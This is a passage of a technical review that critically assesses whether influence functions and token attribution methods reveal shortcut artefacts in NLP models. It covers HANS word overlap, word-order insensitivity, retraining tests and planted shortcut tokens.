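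The coefficients look small because each coefficient a multiplies the square of the influence score. For two examples, one 10 standard deviations above the mean influence and one 10 below, the average overlap on the curve is 100a higher than at a score of zero. The average coefficient for HANS pairs predicted as entailment is 3.28 × 10⁻³, which adds about 0.33, or a third of the words in the hypothesis. For natural MNLI pairs, the average is 0.65 × 10⁻³, which adds about 0.07. At 2 standard deviations, the HANS coefficient adds 0.013.

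The measure therefore depends heavily on a few extreme examples, which have a large effect on the fitted curve. At most 100 of the 10,000 examples can lie 10 or more standard deviations from the mean, because the squares of the normalised scores add up to 10,000. The study gives no margins of error for the coefficients, so it is hard to tell how much they would change with a different training sample.

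### Template sentences, natural sentences and negation

These are the average coefficients, all multiplied by 1,000:

| Test inputs | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs predicted as entailment | 3.28 | not reported |
| HANS pairs predicted as non-entailment | 3.30 | not reported |
| 50 natural MNLI pairs | 0.65 | not reported |
| HANS entailments, original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| HANS entailments, hypothesis negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

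When the model predicts "non-entailment" for a pair with full overlap, HANS accuracy doesn't show whether it failed to detect the overlap or detected it and still gave that answer. Han and colleagues favour the second explanation, because overlap is equally common among the most influential examples in the first two rows.

However, the coefficient can't show which label the overlap favoured. With only two labels, whatever supports one opposes the other, so calculating influence on the label the model did not choose would reverse the sign of every normalised score. This would flip the curve from left to right but leave *a* unchanged.

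A pair can have a high coefficient even when the model's prediction breaks the overlap rule. In one pair that the team plotted, the premise is "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists", and the hypothesis is "The senators called the tourists". All three heuristics that McCoy and colleagues tested give the answer "entailment", which is also the correct label in the study's published code and data, *Influence function analysis*. The model predicted "non-entailment", yet the coefficient for this pair was 3.59 × 10⁻³, above the average.

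Han and colleagues concluded from the much lower coefficient on natural pairs that the model relies less on overlap for these pairs than for HANS pairs. But the natural pairs also tend to have much less overlap. In the pair they plotted, the premise calls someone "a draft dodger" and the hypothesis is "They dodged the draft, I'll have you know", so "draft" is the only one of the hypothesis's eight words that also occurs in the premise. A fairer comparison would use natural pairs with full overlap, or at least check whether the coefficient rises with the test pair's overlap.

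For the negation experiment, Han and colleagues negated the hypothesis in each HANS pair whose correct label is entailment, which changes the correct label to non-entailment. For example, "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor". The published data contain 15 such pairs, which is probably why the overlap coefficient for the originals differs from those in the first two rows. After the edit, the overlap coefficient fell by more than four fifths and the negation coefficient changed from negative to positive. They took this as confirmation that the model recognises both artefacts and that the two compete.

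However, the edit also reduced word overlap. "Did", "not" and "see" do not occur in the premise about the lawyers, so only four of the seven words in the new hypothesis still overlap. The same is true of 13 of the 15 pairs, and the average overlap across all 15 falls from 100% to about 54%. This may explain part or all of the drop in the overlap coefficient, even if the two cues do not compete. Negating both sentences would avoid the problem, as in "Definitely the artists did not mention the professor" and "The artists did not mention the professor". That pair contains a negation and still has full overlap. Its correct label is entailment, so it would also show whether the model relies on the negation or the overlap.

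The new negation effect is also small. A coefficient of 0.27 × 10⁻³ adds about 0.03 at 10 standard deviations, or three percentage points if negation is coded as present or absent. The original coefficient of −1.13 × 10⁻³ subtracts about 0.11.

### Why the pattern is not sufficient

Han and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns as a first step and suggest testing a larger set of possible artefacts. They caution that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient. In a very small model, for example, the U-shape can appear even when the classifier gives overlap no weight.

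Suppose a classifier's only input is x, which is 1 for a pair with full overlap and 0 for a pair with none. It predicts entailment with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ), where w is the weight it learns. It is trained on eight pairs, four with full overlap and four with none. The pairs with x = 0 do not affect w, so their influence scores are zero.

In the first version, two of the four overlapping pairs are entailments and two are not. The best weight is w = 0, so the classifier gives entailment a probability of 50% whether or not the words overlap. For a test pair with full overlap, the two overlapping entailments support an entailment prediction, and the two overlapping non-entailments oppose it equally strongly. After normalisation, their influence scores are +1.41 and −1.41. The curve overlap = 0.5s² passes through all eight points, so a is 0.5.

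In the second version, three of the four overlapping pairs are entailments. The weight is ln 3, about 1.10, and overlap raises the probability of entailment from 50% to 75%. The three supporters each have a normalised score of 0.82, and the single opponent has a score of −2.45. Another curve passes through all the points, and its quadratic coefficient is again exactly 0.5.

| Overlapping training pairs | Learned weight on overlap | Probability of entailment, without and with overlap | a | b |
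|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 entailments, 2 non-entailments | 0 | 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 entailments, 1 non-entailment | 1.10 | 50%, 75% | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The coefficient a is the same for a classifier that ignores overlap and one that relies only on it. In this model, a equals the share of training pairs that have full overlap, however the labels are distributed among them (as long as both labels occur). The linear coefficient b distinguishes the two classifiers, but Han and colleagues don't report it. In BERT, b would also depend on many other properties of the examples, so it wouldn't isolate reliance on overlap either.

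The influence scores in the first version are correct. The classifier ignores overlap because two examples pull the weight up and two pull it down. Retraining without the two supporters would let the opponents push w below zero, and the probability of entailment would fall. An example can therefore influence a prediction through a feature that the current model does not use. Changing the overlap of the test pair is more informative here, because it changes the output of only the second classifier.

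BERT is far more complicated, but the same mechanism is an alternative explanation for the 2020 results. A training example tends to score highly when its gradient resembles that of the test input, and two inputs with the same surface form may well have similar gradients whether or not that form decided the prediction. All the coefficients fit this explanation. HANS pairs have full overlap and bring high-overlap training examples to the extremes. The natural and negated pairs have less overlap, and their effect is weaker. Training examples with negation move towards the extremes only when the test pair also contains negation.

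There is evidence that influence scores can reflect more than shared vocabulary. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each, they excluded the training sentences that contain the phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. These sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high on vocabulary similarity to the test sentences as a random group matched for length and word frequency. But they met at least some of the phenomenon's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. Retraining without them lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without the random group.

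This makes it more credible that influential examples could reveal an abstract artefact such as lexical overlap. It counts against the simplest resemblance account, in which only shared words matter, but doesn't rule out resemblance in structure. Dai and colleagues' results also concern thousands of sentences taken together and hundreds of test pairs per phenomenon, so they don't show that six examples can explain one prediction.

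Differences in the size of training gradients can also produce misleading patterns. An example with a very large gradient can get an extreme score for many test inputs. If pairs with high overlap tend to have larger gradients, they will produce a U-shape even for test pairs where overlap is irrelevant. The coefficient of 0.65 × 10⁻³ on natural pairs could partly reflect this. Gradient size is less likely to explain the large gap between HANS and natural pairs, because both sets of scores come from the same training examples. Dai and colleagues rescale their influence scores to limit this effect, but the 2020 study normalises only across the whole training set, which leaves differences in gradient size between examples in place.

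### Is the pattern even necessary?

A developer can't safely conclude that a model doesn't exploit an artefact just because the artefact is absent from the most influential training examples. The influence of a training example shrinks as the model becomes more confident about its label, because its loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. That factor is 0.01 for an example with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for one with p = 0.1. Entailments with full overlap are the easiest examples for a model that has learned the overlap rule, so they may have very little influence by the end of training. Counterexamples that the rule gets wrong would then rank higher. However, the identical sentences at the top of the manager and secretary list show that simple examples can still rank highly.

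Dai and colleagues' rankings give another reason for doubt, because most of the influential sentences did not contain the grammatical phenomenon in question. Sentences with the phenomenon were more common among the 60,000 most influential than in the whole corpus, but they made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon, and under 19% for 14 of the 15. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Under the Influence*, using language models whose training data they split by whether a sentence had a chosen property. The most influential examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property.

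The property in both studies was a grammatical pattern or a fact that people want a model to learn, so shortcuts may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that finding the artefact among the top examples is evidence, of varying strength, that the model relies on it, and that not finding it there is weak evidence that the model doesn't.

### Patterns named beforehand and patterns found by eye

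Han and colleagues could measure word overlap because McCoy and colleagues had already proposed it as a heuristic. Naming the artefact beforehand stops a researcher from searching through the influential examples until some pattern turns up. But the coefficient then shows only whether this feature is more common at the extremes, not whether another feature would fit better.

Length is one such feature, because a short hypothesis has fewer words that could be missing from the premise. HANS sentences are short, and so are the premises in three of the four supporting examples. Sindlinger and colleagues raise the same concern about features that merely tend to co-occur with the property of interest. A regression with length, genre and overlap as separate predictors would at least show whether overlap adds predictive power beyond the other two. The 2020 study instead reports a separate curve for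 each artefact.

The risk is greater for patterns that nobody named in advance, such as the reversed phrases. Four of the six examples in the table contain an apostrophe, and two report what someone said. Nobody would take either pattern as an explanation of the prediction, but both are about as visible as the reversals. If a reader could think of 20 independent patterns, each with a 10% chance of appearing in a handful of examples by accident, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The reversals seem more convincing because the test pair has them too and because word order matters to its meaning. They are therefore worth testing, but that requires more than a single list of examples.

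Sindlinger and colleagues' method would help here. They take two versions of a test sentence that differ only in the property being studied, and subtract each training example's influence on one version from its influence on the other. The effects of what the versions share should largely cancel out. For the manager and secretary, the second version could keep the premise and use the hypothesis "The manager encouraged the secretary". Both versions have full overlap and the same content words, but only one is an entailment. Training examples that rank highly on the difference would be better candidates for showing how the model learned about word order, if it had. Han and colleagues' 30 pairs already include a passive like the second version, "The banker was encouraged by the athletes" with "The banker encouraged the athletes", although it uses different nouns.

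### Shuffled sentences as independent evidence

Changing the word order of the input and checking the model's predictions can also show whether it uses word order, without requiring influence scores. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models trained on MNLI this way in *UnNatural Language Inference*. They made 100 versions of each pair, shuffling the premise and the hypothesis separately so that no word kept its original position. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still predicted "entailment" when the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats" and the premise was shuffled in the same way.

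Their best-known result is that, for 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave the original's correct label to at least one shuffled version. Its accuracy on the normal pairs was 90.6%. The 98.7% is weaker evidence against RoBERTa than it seems, because a model that guessed at random among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts for every pair. A model that ignored word order completely would give the same answer to every version of a pair, so it would score exactly 90.6%. RoBERTa's higher figure shows that shuffling sometimes changed its answer from wrong to right.

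The better evidence is that the model usually labeled many of the shuffled versions correctly, and that its output probabilities differed significantly from an even split. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the models behaved most like one that uses only which words are present, though not exactly like it. They found the same general insensitivity to word order in older network designs and in Chinese.

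Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran a similar test on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks. They included two tasks related to MNLI, each with two labels, but not MNLI itself. RTE is a smaller NLI dataset, and in QNLI the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They altered the hypothesis in RTE and the question in QNLI. They used only examples that the model had classified correctly, half with each label, so accuracy before the change was 100%, and a model that rejected every altered sentence would score 50%. They averaged the results over classifiers built on BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

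| Change to one sentence | RTE accuracy | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All words shuffled | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Two random nouns swapped | 85.9% | 94.3% |

Half of these examples were already negative, so a model could get them right by always predicting the negative label. But even if the models got every negative example right after the shuffle, they must have kept the positive label for at least 51% of the positive RTE examples and 79% of the positive QNLI examples. For noun swaps, the minimums are 72% and 89%.

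The noun swaps most resemble the HANS pairs because the altered sentence remains grammatical while its meaning often changes. One altered question was "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", although in the passage Phillips had managed Apollo. A RoBERTa classifier still predicted with 99% confidence that the passage contained the answer. Some swaps leave the correct label unchanged. For example, exchanging the nouns in "the doctor and the lawyer" does not change who is present. Pham and colleagues chose the nouns at random, so the accuracy after noun swaps somewhat overstates how often the models were wrong.

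They also found out how RoBERTa could match words without using their order. Its 144 attention heads pass information between words. In 15 of them, the strongest links between question and passage tended to connect similar words, wherever those words stood. When they switched off these 15 heads, accuracy on 5,000 QNLI examples fell from 100% to 75.5%. Switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. This is stronger evidence of reliance on word matching than a pattern in the training examples, because switching off the heads changed the predictions. The heads may have other functions, so lost matches may not explain the whole drop.

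These studies support the overlap reading of the manager and secretary list and weaken the word-order reading. If a model is largely insensitive to word order, training examples with shared words will have similar effects whether the phrases come in the same order or the reverse, and some reversals will be among the influential examples by chance. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues trained is consistent with this explanation, since it misclassified every HANS pair with swapped subject and object. But neither shuffling study tested the BERT model in the 2020 comparison, and word order did affect a fair number of predictions on RTE.

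The insensitivity is at least partly a result of training. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped before training it on RTE as usual. Its accuracy on shuffled RTE hypotheses dropped, as desired, from 80.8% to 64.0%, while its average accuracy on normal RTE examples rose slightly from 72.2% to 73.2%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a more direct approach, which trains an NLI model to give scrambled sentences an extra label for invalid input. The model also learned to flag scrambled sentences from an NLI dataset it had not trained on. However, recognising a scrambled sentence is easier than working out who encouraged whom in a grammatical sentence such as "The manager encouraged the secretary".

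## Whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining

An influence score predicts how a model's output would change if it were retrained without a given training example. When the model is small, researchers can test this by retraining it. In their 2020 comparison, Han and colleagues did this for every test input. They removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, retrained BERT and measured how its confidence in the original prediction changed. The removed examples were either those that most supported the prediction, those that most opposed it, those with scores nearest zero, or a random selection. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

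| Examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporters | −6.00 (±1.12) | −11.62 (±2.09) |
| Strongest opponents | +0.17 (±0.50) | +2.01 (±1.44) |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.30 (±0.54) | +1.01 (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67 (±0.54) | +0.13 (±1.07) |

Removing the supporters lowered confidence much more than random removal did, so the scores are informative about the effect of retraining. The evidence for the opponents is weaker, because in NLI removing them raised confidence by only 1.88 points more than random removal, and the margins of the two figures overlap. The overlap measure from the same study relies on opponents as much as on supporters.

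Part of the drop may come from a change in label frequencies. With two labels, most strong supporters probably have the predicted label, as all four in the manager and secretary list do. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailments, so removing 1,000 entailments from the sample would cut their share from 33% to 26%. A classifier that adjusted only to the new label frequencies would multiply its odds of "entailment" by 0.7, which would lower a prediction's confidence from 90% to about 86%, whichever 1,000 entailments were removed. Random removal doesn't control for this because it barely changes the label shares, but removing 1,000 random examples with the predicted label would control for it.

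### A thousand examples or ten

Someone who consults influence scores reads perhaps ten examples, not 1,000. The NLI drop averages about 0.012 points per removed example, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about 2 points. A group of 1,000 can also pass the test even if the individual scores are poor, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the true effects of training examples on a prediction add up, and both the effects and the influence scores are normally distributed. Suppose also that the correlation between score and true effect is only 0.1, so the scores explain 1% of the variation in effects. The total effect of the 1,000 top-scoring examples would still be more than five times the standard deviation of the total for 1,000 random examples, whose effects mostly cancel out. But only about 63% of the ten highest-ranked examples would support the prediction, compared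 with 50% of examples picked at random. With a correlation of 0.5, about 97% of the top ten would support it.

The removal test would succeed in both cases, so researchers have to compare individual scores with individual retraining runs to find out which is closer to the truth.

### Fragility in deep networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the actual effects of retraining for small networks and image classifiers. Their smallest networks classified flowers from the Iris dataset, which let them compute the exact Hessian. They chose the test flower with the highest loss, retrained leaving out one training example at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects for the most influential sixth of the training data.

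For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the estimated parameter changes became particularly inaccurate beyond five layers. Replacing the exact Hessian with the usual numerical approximation made little difference on Iris, so most of the error had other causes. The accuracy of the estimates also varied a lot between test points.

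On ImageNet, a very large image collection, Basu and colleagues found that even retraining gave noisy results. A low correlation there between influence scores and the effects of retraining may mean that the scores are bad estimates, that the effect of one image is smaller than the random variation between training runs, or both.

None of these models processed language, so the correlations can't be carried over to BERT. But BERT is much wider and deeper than the Iris networks, and the trend with network size gives no reason to expect accurate scores for single examples. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, they revisited the earlier experiments and examined the metrics and procedures used for validation.

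### A different target

Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions are often accurate but estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They split the mismatch into five parts. Three are differences in the target: retraining from a new random start, the damping term that keeps the parameters near their trained values, and stopping before the loss reaches its minimum. The other two are calculation errors, from linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the differences in the target accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the calculation errors were at least ten times smaller.

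They therefore defined a target without those three differences, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θ̂) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² + ε L(z, θ)

Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its output at the trained parameters θ̂. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Setting ε to −1/n, as for a deletion, favors parameters that increase the loss on example z, while the other terms keep the model's outputs and parameters close to their original values.

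Every Dᵢ is zero at θ̂ and cannot be lower, so θ̂ is the minimum when ε is zero, even if training stopped early. Approximating the response to a small ε by a straight line then gives

Δ ≈ −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, replaces the Hessian and has no negative curvature for such losses. This is the formula that researchers were already using for large networks. *Steering by Influence* accordingly describes it as an exact influence for a different object rather than an approximation.

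The reply does not explain every low correlation in the same way. Basu and colleagues retrained their Iris networks from the already trained parameters, so a new random start can't explain their low correlations. Damping could explain them, because the Hessian of the network without weight decay was singular and they had to add a damping term of 0.001.

Bae and colleagues argue that the new target still serves many of the original purposes, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. But the change matters for shortcuts, because a developer who finds an overlapping sentence pair at the top of the list may want to know whether a model retrained without it would still learn the overlap rule. It probably would, because the many other entailments with full overlap in MNLI would still teach the rule. The score instead estimates how the finished model's prediction would move if the model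 had to get worse at this pair while changing as little as possible elsewhere. A high score is evidence that the current model processes the pair and the test input in related ways, but it doesn't show that the pair created the rule.

Retraining without one example is also a questionable standard. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that its results are very sensitive to randomness in training and can miss effects that examples have only as a group.

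### Retraining language models without the influential sentences

The grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues was a stricter removal test than the one on BERT. For each phenomenon, they removed 60,000 influential sentences, only about 2.5% of the training corpus. Each retrained model started from the same initial parameters as the original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order, which removes much of the random variation from the comparison. They chose the influential sentences with one set of test pairs and measured accuracy on another.

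Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group did, for all 15 phenomena and all five original models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points. The influential sentences are unlikely to have been simply useful for everything, because removing those chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points but on another by only 0.3. Similar wording is also unlikely to explain the effect, because removing the 60,000 best matches according to BM25, a standard search-engine score based on shared words, lowered accuracy less.

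The drops were largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, such as one on which they scored 31%. One exception was sentences with the word "only". The models scored 82% on these, but removing the influential sentences lowered the score by 42 points more than removing the random group did. Dai and colleagues suggest that such a drop may reveal that an ability is fragile despite a good score, which would also be useful for finding shortcuts.

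Dai and colleagues caution that their experiment does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The scores may also miss redundant sentences, which matter only when all of them are removed. This weakness is important for a common artefact like word overlap. The compute required also limits how often anyone can repeat the test. The team trained 270 models with some of the data removed, and the validation took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

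### What the top ten contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the short lists of influential training examples that people read. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that have a certain property. For test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. The table gives the best result among three influence methods for the largest models.

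| Property | Example | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars. | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore. | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | 30% |
| Facts about two entities | Paris is the capital of France. | 35% |

These figures come from the team's subtraction method, which needs both a right and a wrong version of each test item. For reflexives and negation, the ordinary ranking, which uses no wrong version, was not sufficient. A developer explaining a single prediction usually has only the ordinary ranking.

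Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The lists for facts were harder to interpret. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their scaling. They gave every gradient the same length so that examples with large gradients would not dominate, which increased the weight of a single name in a very short text. Someone looking for shortcuts could easily mistake this effect of the scaling for a shortcut the model had learned.

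The right list for a fact is also less certain. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the largest model's score by 32 points on words that need a negation, but by only 3 to 4 points on facts. All the results come from a single random seed.

### The choice of approximation

The three influence methods differ in how they handle curvature. The simplest ignores it and compares gradients directly. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two smaller matrices. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its full Hessian would have about 348 billion entries, while K-FAC's two 768 × 768 matrices have about 1.2 million in total. TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC performed best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient comparison was consistently the weakest.

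Users therefore need to know how much a ranking depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, ranking 1,000 random training documents each time. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Gradient rankings had almost no correlation with text-embedding rankings. Plain gradient comparison and influence functions with a Hessian, which both use gradients, also correlated very little, though more than methods from different families did.

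Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Only methods from the same family consistently reached an accuracy above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that such methods are partly interchangeable even when their full rankings differ. However, the test fits a new weight for every test input, and that weight can be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in reverse order would also count as a perfect predictor. Reversing the order changes the explanation for someone who wants to know whether a training example supports or opposes a prediction.

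### Similarity search as a substitute

Searching for training examples that resemble the test input takes far less compute than calculating influence functions. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021) tested whether it gives comparable results on two datasets, one of them SST-2. According to Schoenegger and Roth's summary, some simple gradient methods on BERT correlated highly with the more compute-intensive ones that use a Hessian, but similarity search correlated only modestly with the gradient methods.

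A modest correlation doesn't show which of the two is closer to retraining. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compares both using the linear datamodeling score, which is the correlation, across many subsets of the training data, between the sum of the scores of a subset's examples and the subset's actual effect on the model. The table shows results for language models of two sizes, averaged over 500 test texts. LoGRA is an influence-function method that works with compressed gradients.

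| Method | What it compares | 286M parameters | 1.38B parameters | Runtime in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words, weighted by rarity | 0.084 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | Text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGRA | Gradients | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| STRIDE | Learned changes in activations | 0.158 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE is the team's own method, so others need to confirm its lead. It is more striking that every correlation is low, and that text embeddings predicted the effects of retraining the larger model slightly better than influence functions did, in a fraction of the time. The low correlations are compatible with the successful removal tests, because random subsets mix supporters and opponents, whose effects largely cancel, whereas the removal tests group the supporters together. Random variation in training can lower the correlations further, so they may understate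 the quality of the individual scores.

The methods' ranking also depends on the data. On FLAN, a collection of instructions used for fine-tuning, LoGRA scored 0.133, compared with 0.025 for TF-IDF and 0.009 for text embeddings. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers, text embeddings scored highest, but all three methods were between 0.248 and 0.268.

A similarity search that uses only the texts has a further weakness for detecting shortcuts, because it returns the same neighbours whether or not the model relies on word overlap. Dagli and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with maths problems that they had deliberately leaked into a model's training data. A learned similarity method called AirRep found the leaked copy for 89.8% of the problems that the model had memorised and for 94.2% of those it had not. Its success at finding copies was therefore unrelated to whether the model had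 learned anything from them.

### Tracing an identity-term shortcut to stages of training

Single examples have small effects that are hard to verify, so some researchers score larger parts of training. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the final model would behave if the updates from one stage of training had not occurred. The method records every update and calculates how its effect would carry through all later updates, accounting for the curvature of the loss at each step. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

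Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma-3 language model on CivilComments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity. In these data, words for race, gender or religion correlate with the toxic label, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. The researchers divided the training into ten stages and estimated how much each stage helped the model to predict the presence of identity terms instead of toxicity. The estimated effect was positive for eight stages and negative for two. The likelihood that the model assigned to the identity label fell when they retrained it without the three most positive stages, and rose when they skipped the two negative ones.

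The influence scores predicted the direction of the effect correctly both times, but the results do not yet show that the effect is specific to the shortcut. Toxicity and identity terms are correlated in the data, so a model that has learned less about toxicity may also be worse at predicting identity terms. Skipping three random stages, and reporting toxicity accuracy each time, would show whether the selected stages contributed to the shortcut in particular.

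The team also compared the size of the estimated effects with the actual effects in another experiment, which had three stages with different data in each. For CivilComments, the correlations across test comments were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they were between 0.55 and 0.84. These correlations are far higher than those for individual documents, but the estimates are for an entire stage and don't show which comments in it were responsible.

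The method also works best when the data differ between stages. Zhang and colleagues planted poisoned images in a training set and found that the scores could still reveal affected batches, but less clearly when the images were spread evenly across all batches. Artefacts in ordinary shuffled data are spread in the same way. Errors can grow exponentially with the number of later updates, so estimates for early stages are the least reliable.

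### Using a top-ranked example

A developer can treat a top-ranked example as a better lead than a random one, and a group of top-ranked examples as a better lead still. But deleting the example might not change the prediction, and another influence method might not rank it highly. The difference between first and tenth place deserves little weight.

If several top examples share a suspicious feature, the next step is to count how common it is in the rest of the training data. The developer can then remove all the examples with that feature and retrain with several seeds. As a control, the developer can do the same after removing an equal number of examples with the same labels and similar lengths. This is practical for a model trained on 10,000 sentences, and it tests the feature's effect directly, including the effect of redundant examples that influence scores can miss.

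## Planted word and word-order shortcuts as a test of token attribution

Bastings and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data and checked that the classifiers had learned it, so they knew what rule the classifiers followed. A faithful attribution should then rank the planted tokens above all other tokens in the text.

### Planting a rule and checking that the model follows it

The team used three English datasets with two labels each: SST-2, IMDB and Toxicity. IMDB's film reviews are about ten times as long as SST-2's sentences, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The team copied random examples from each dataset, inserted tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and labeled each copy according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger.

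They planted three kinds of shortcut. The sentences below are illustrations, not items from the datasets.

| Shortcut | Rule | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means negative, "#1" means positive | A slow #1 and tedious film | positive |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" count only if "contoken" is also present | A slow #1 and contoken tedious film | positive |
| Ordered pair | Whichever of "#0" and "#1" comes first decides | A slow #0 and tedious #1 film | negative |

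For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels. A single token therefore doesn't predict the label or show that an example is artificial.

They then trained two kinds of model on the mixed data: BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence. To verify that these models used the shortcut, they built test sets in which every text contains it. The lowest accuracy on any of the nine sets was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

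The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that the models follow the shortcut, because it sets the label regardless of the rest of the text. In the two sentiment datasets, the shortcut contradicts the review's sentiment about half the time, so a model that sometimes relied on sentiment instead would have made many mistakes. The 50% scores rule out any other predictor of the planted label in the texts. As a further control, the team ran the attributions on texts where the shortcut always contradicts the original label and got very similar results.

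### Precision and mean rank

The first of two measures is precision@k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision@k = average over texts of (planted tokens among the top k) / k

The second metric, mean rank, is the average number of top-ranked tokens a reader must check to find all the planted ones. The best possible value is 1 for a single planted token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other 15th, its precision@2 for that example is 0.5 and its rank is 15.

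The table gives the precision of two methods, the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm) and gradient times input.

| Model and method | SST-2: single | context | order | IMDB: single | context | order | Toxicity: single | context | order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
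| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets. Its lowest score, 0.87, was for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, where the task was to find two tokens among more than 200. Even there, the mean rank rounds to 2, so a missed token was usually just below the top two. The gradient norm did surprisingly well for a method that other researchers had dismissed because its attribution scores are never negative.

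On the LSTM, however, the gradient norm fell to about 0.5 on all six two-token datasets. The mean rank for the ordered pair on IMDB was 50, so the method tended to find one token of the pair and rank the other far down. Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern, working much better on the LSTM than on BERT. But its perfect score for the single token on IMDB dropped to 0.35 for the token in context, with a mean rank of 212 in reviews of about 240 tokens. A method that finds single tokens therefore may not find pairs, even with the same type of model and the same texts.

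Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gradient norm works better on BERT because of its residual connections, which let information skip layers and may make gradients less noisy. They report a single run for each model, so the exact figures could change with a different random seed. The overall contrast is more secure, since the gradient norm beat gradient times input in all nine BERT models.

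### Large scores with the wrong sign

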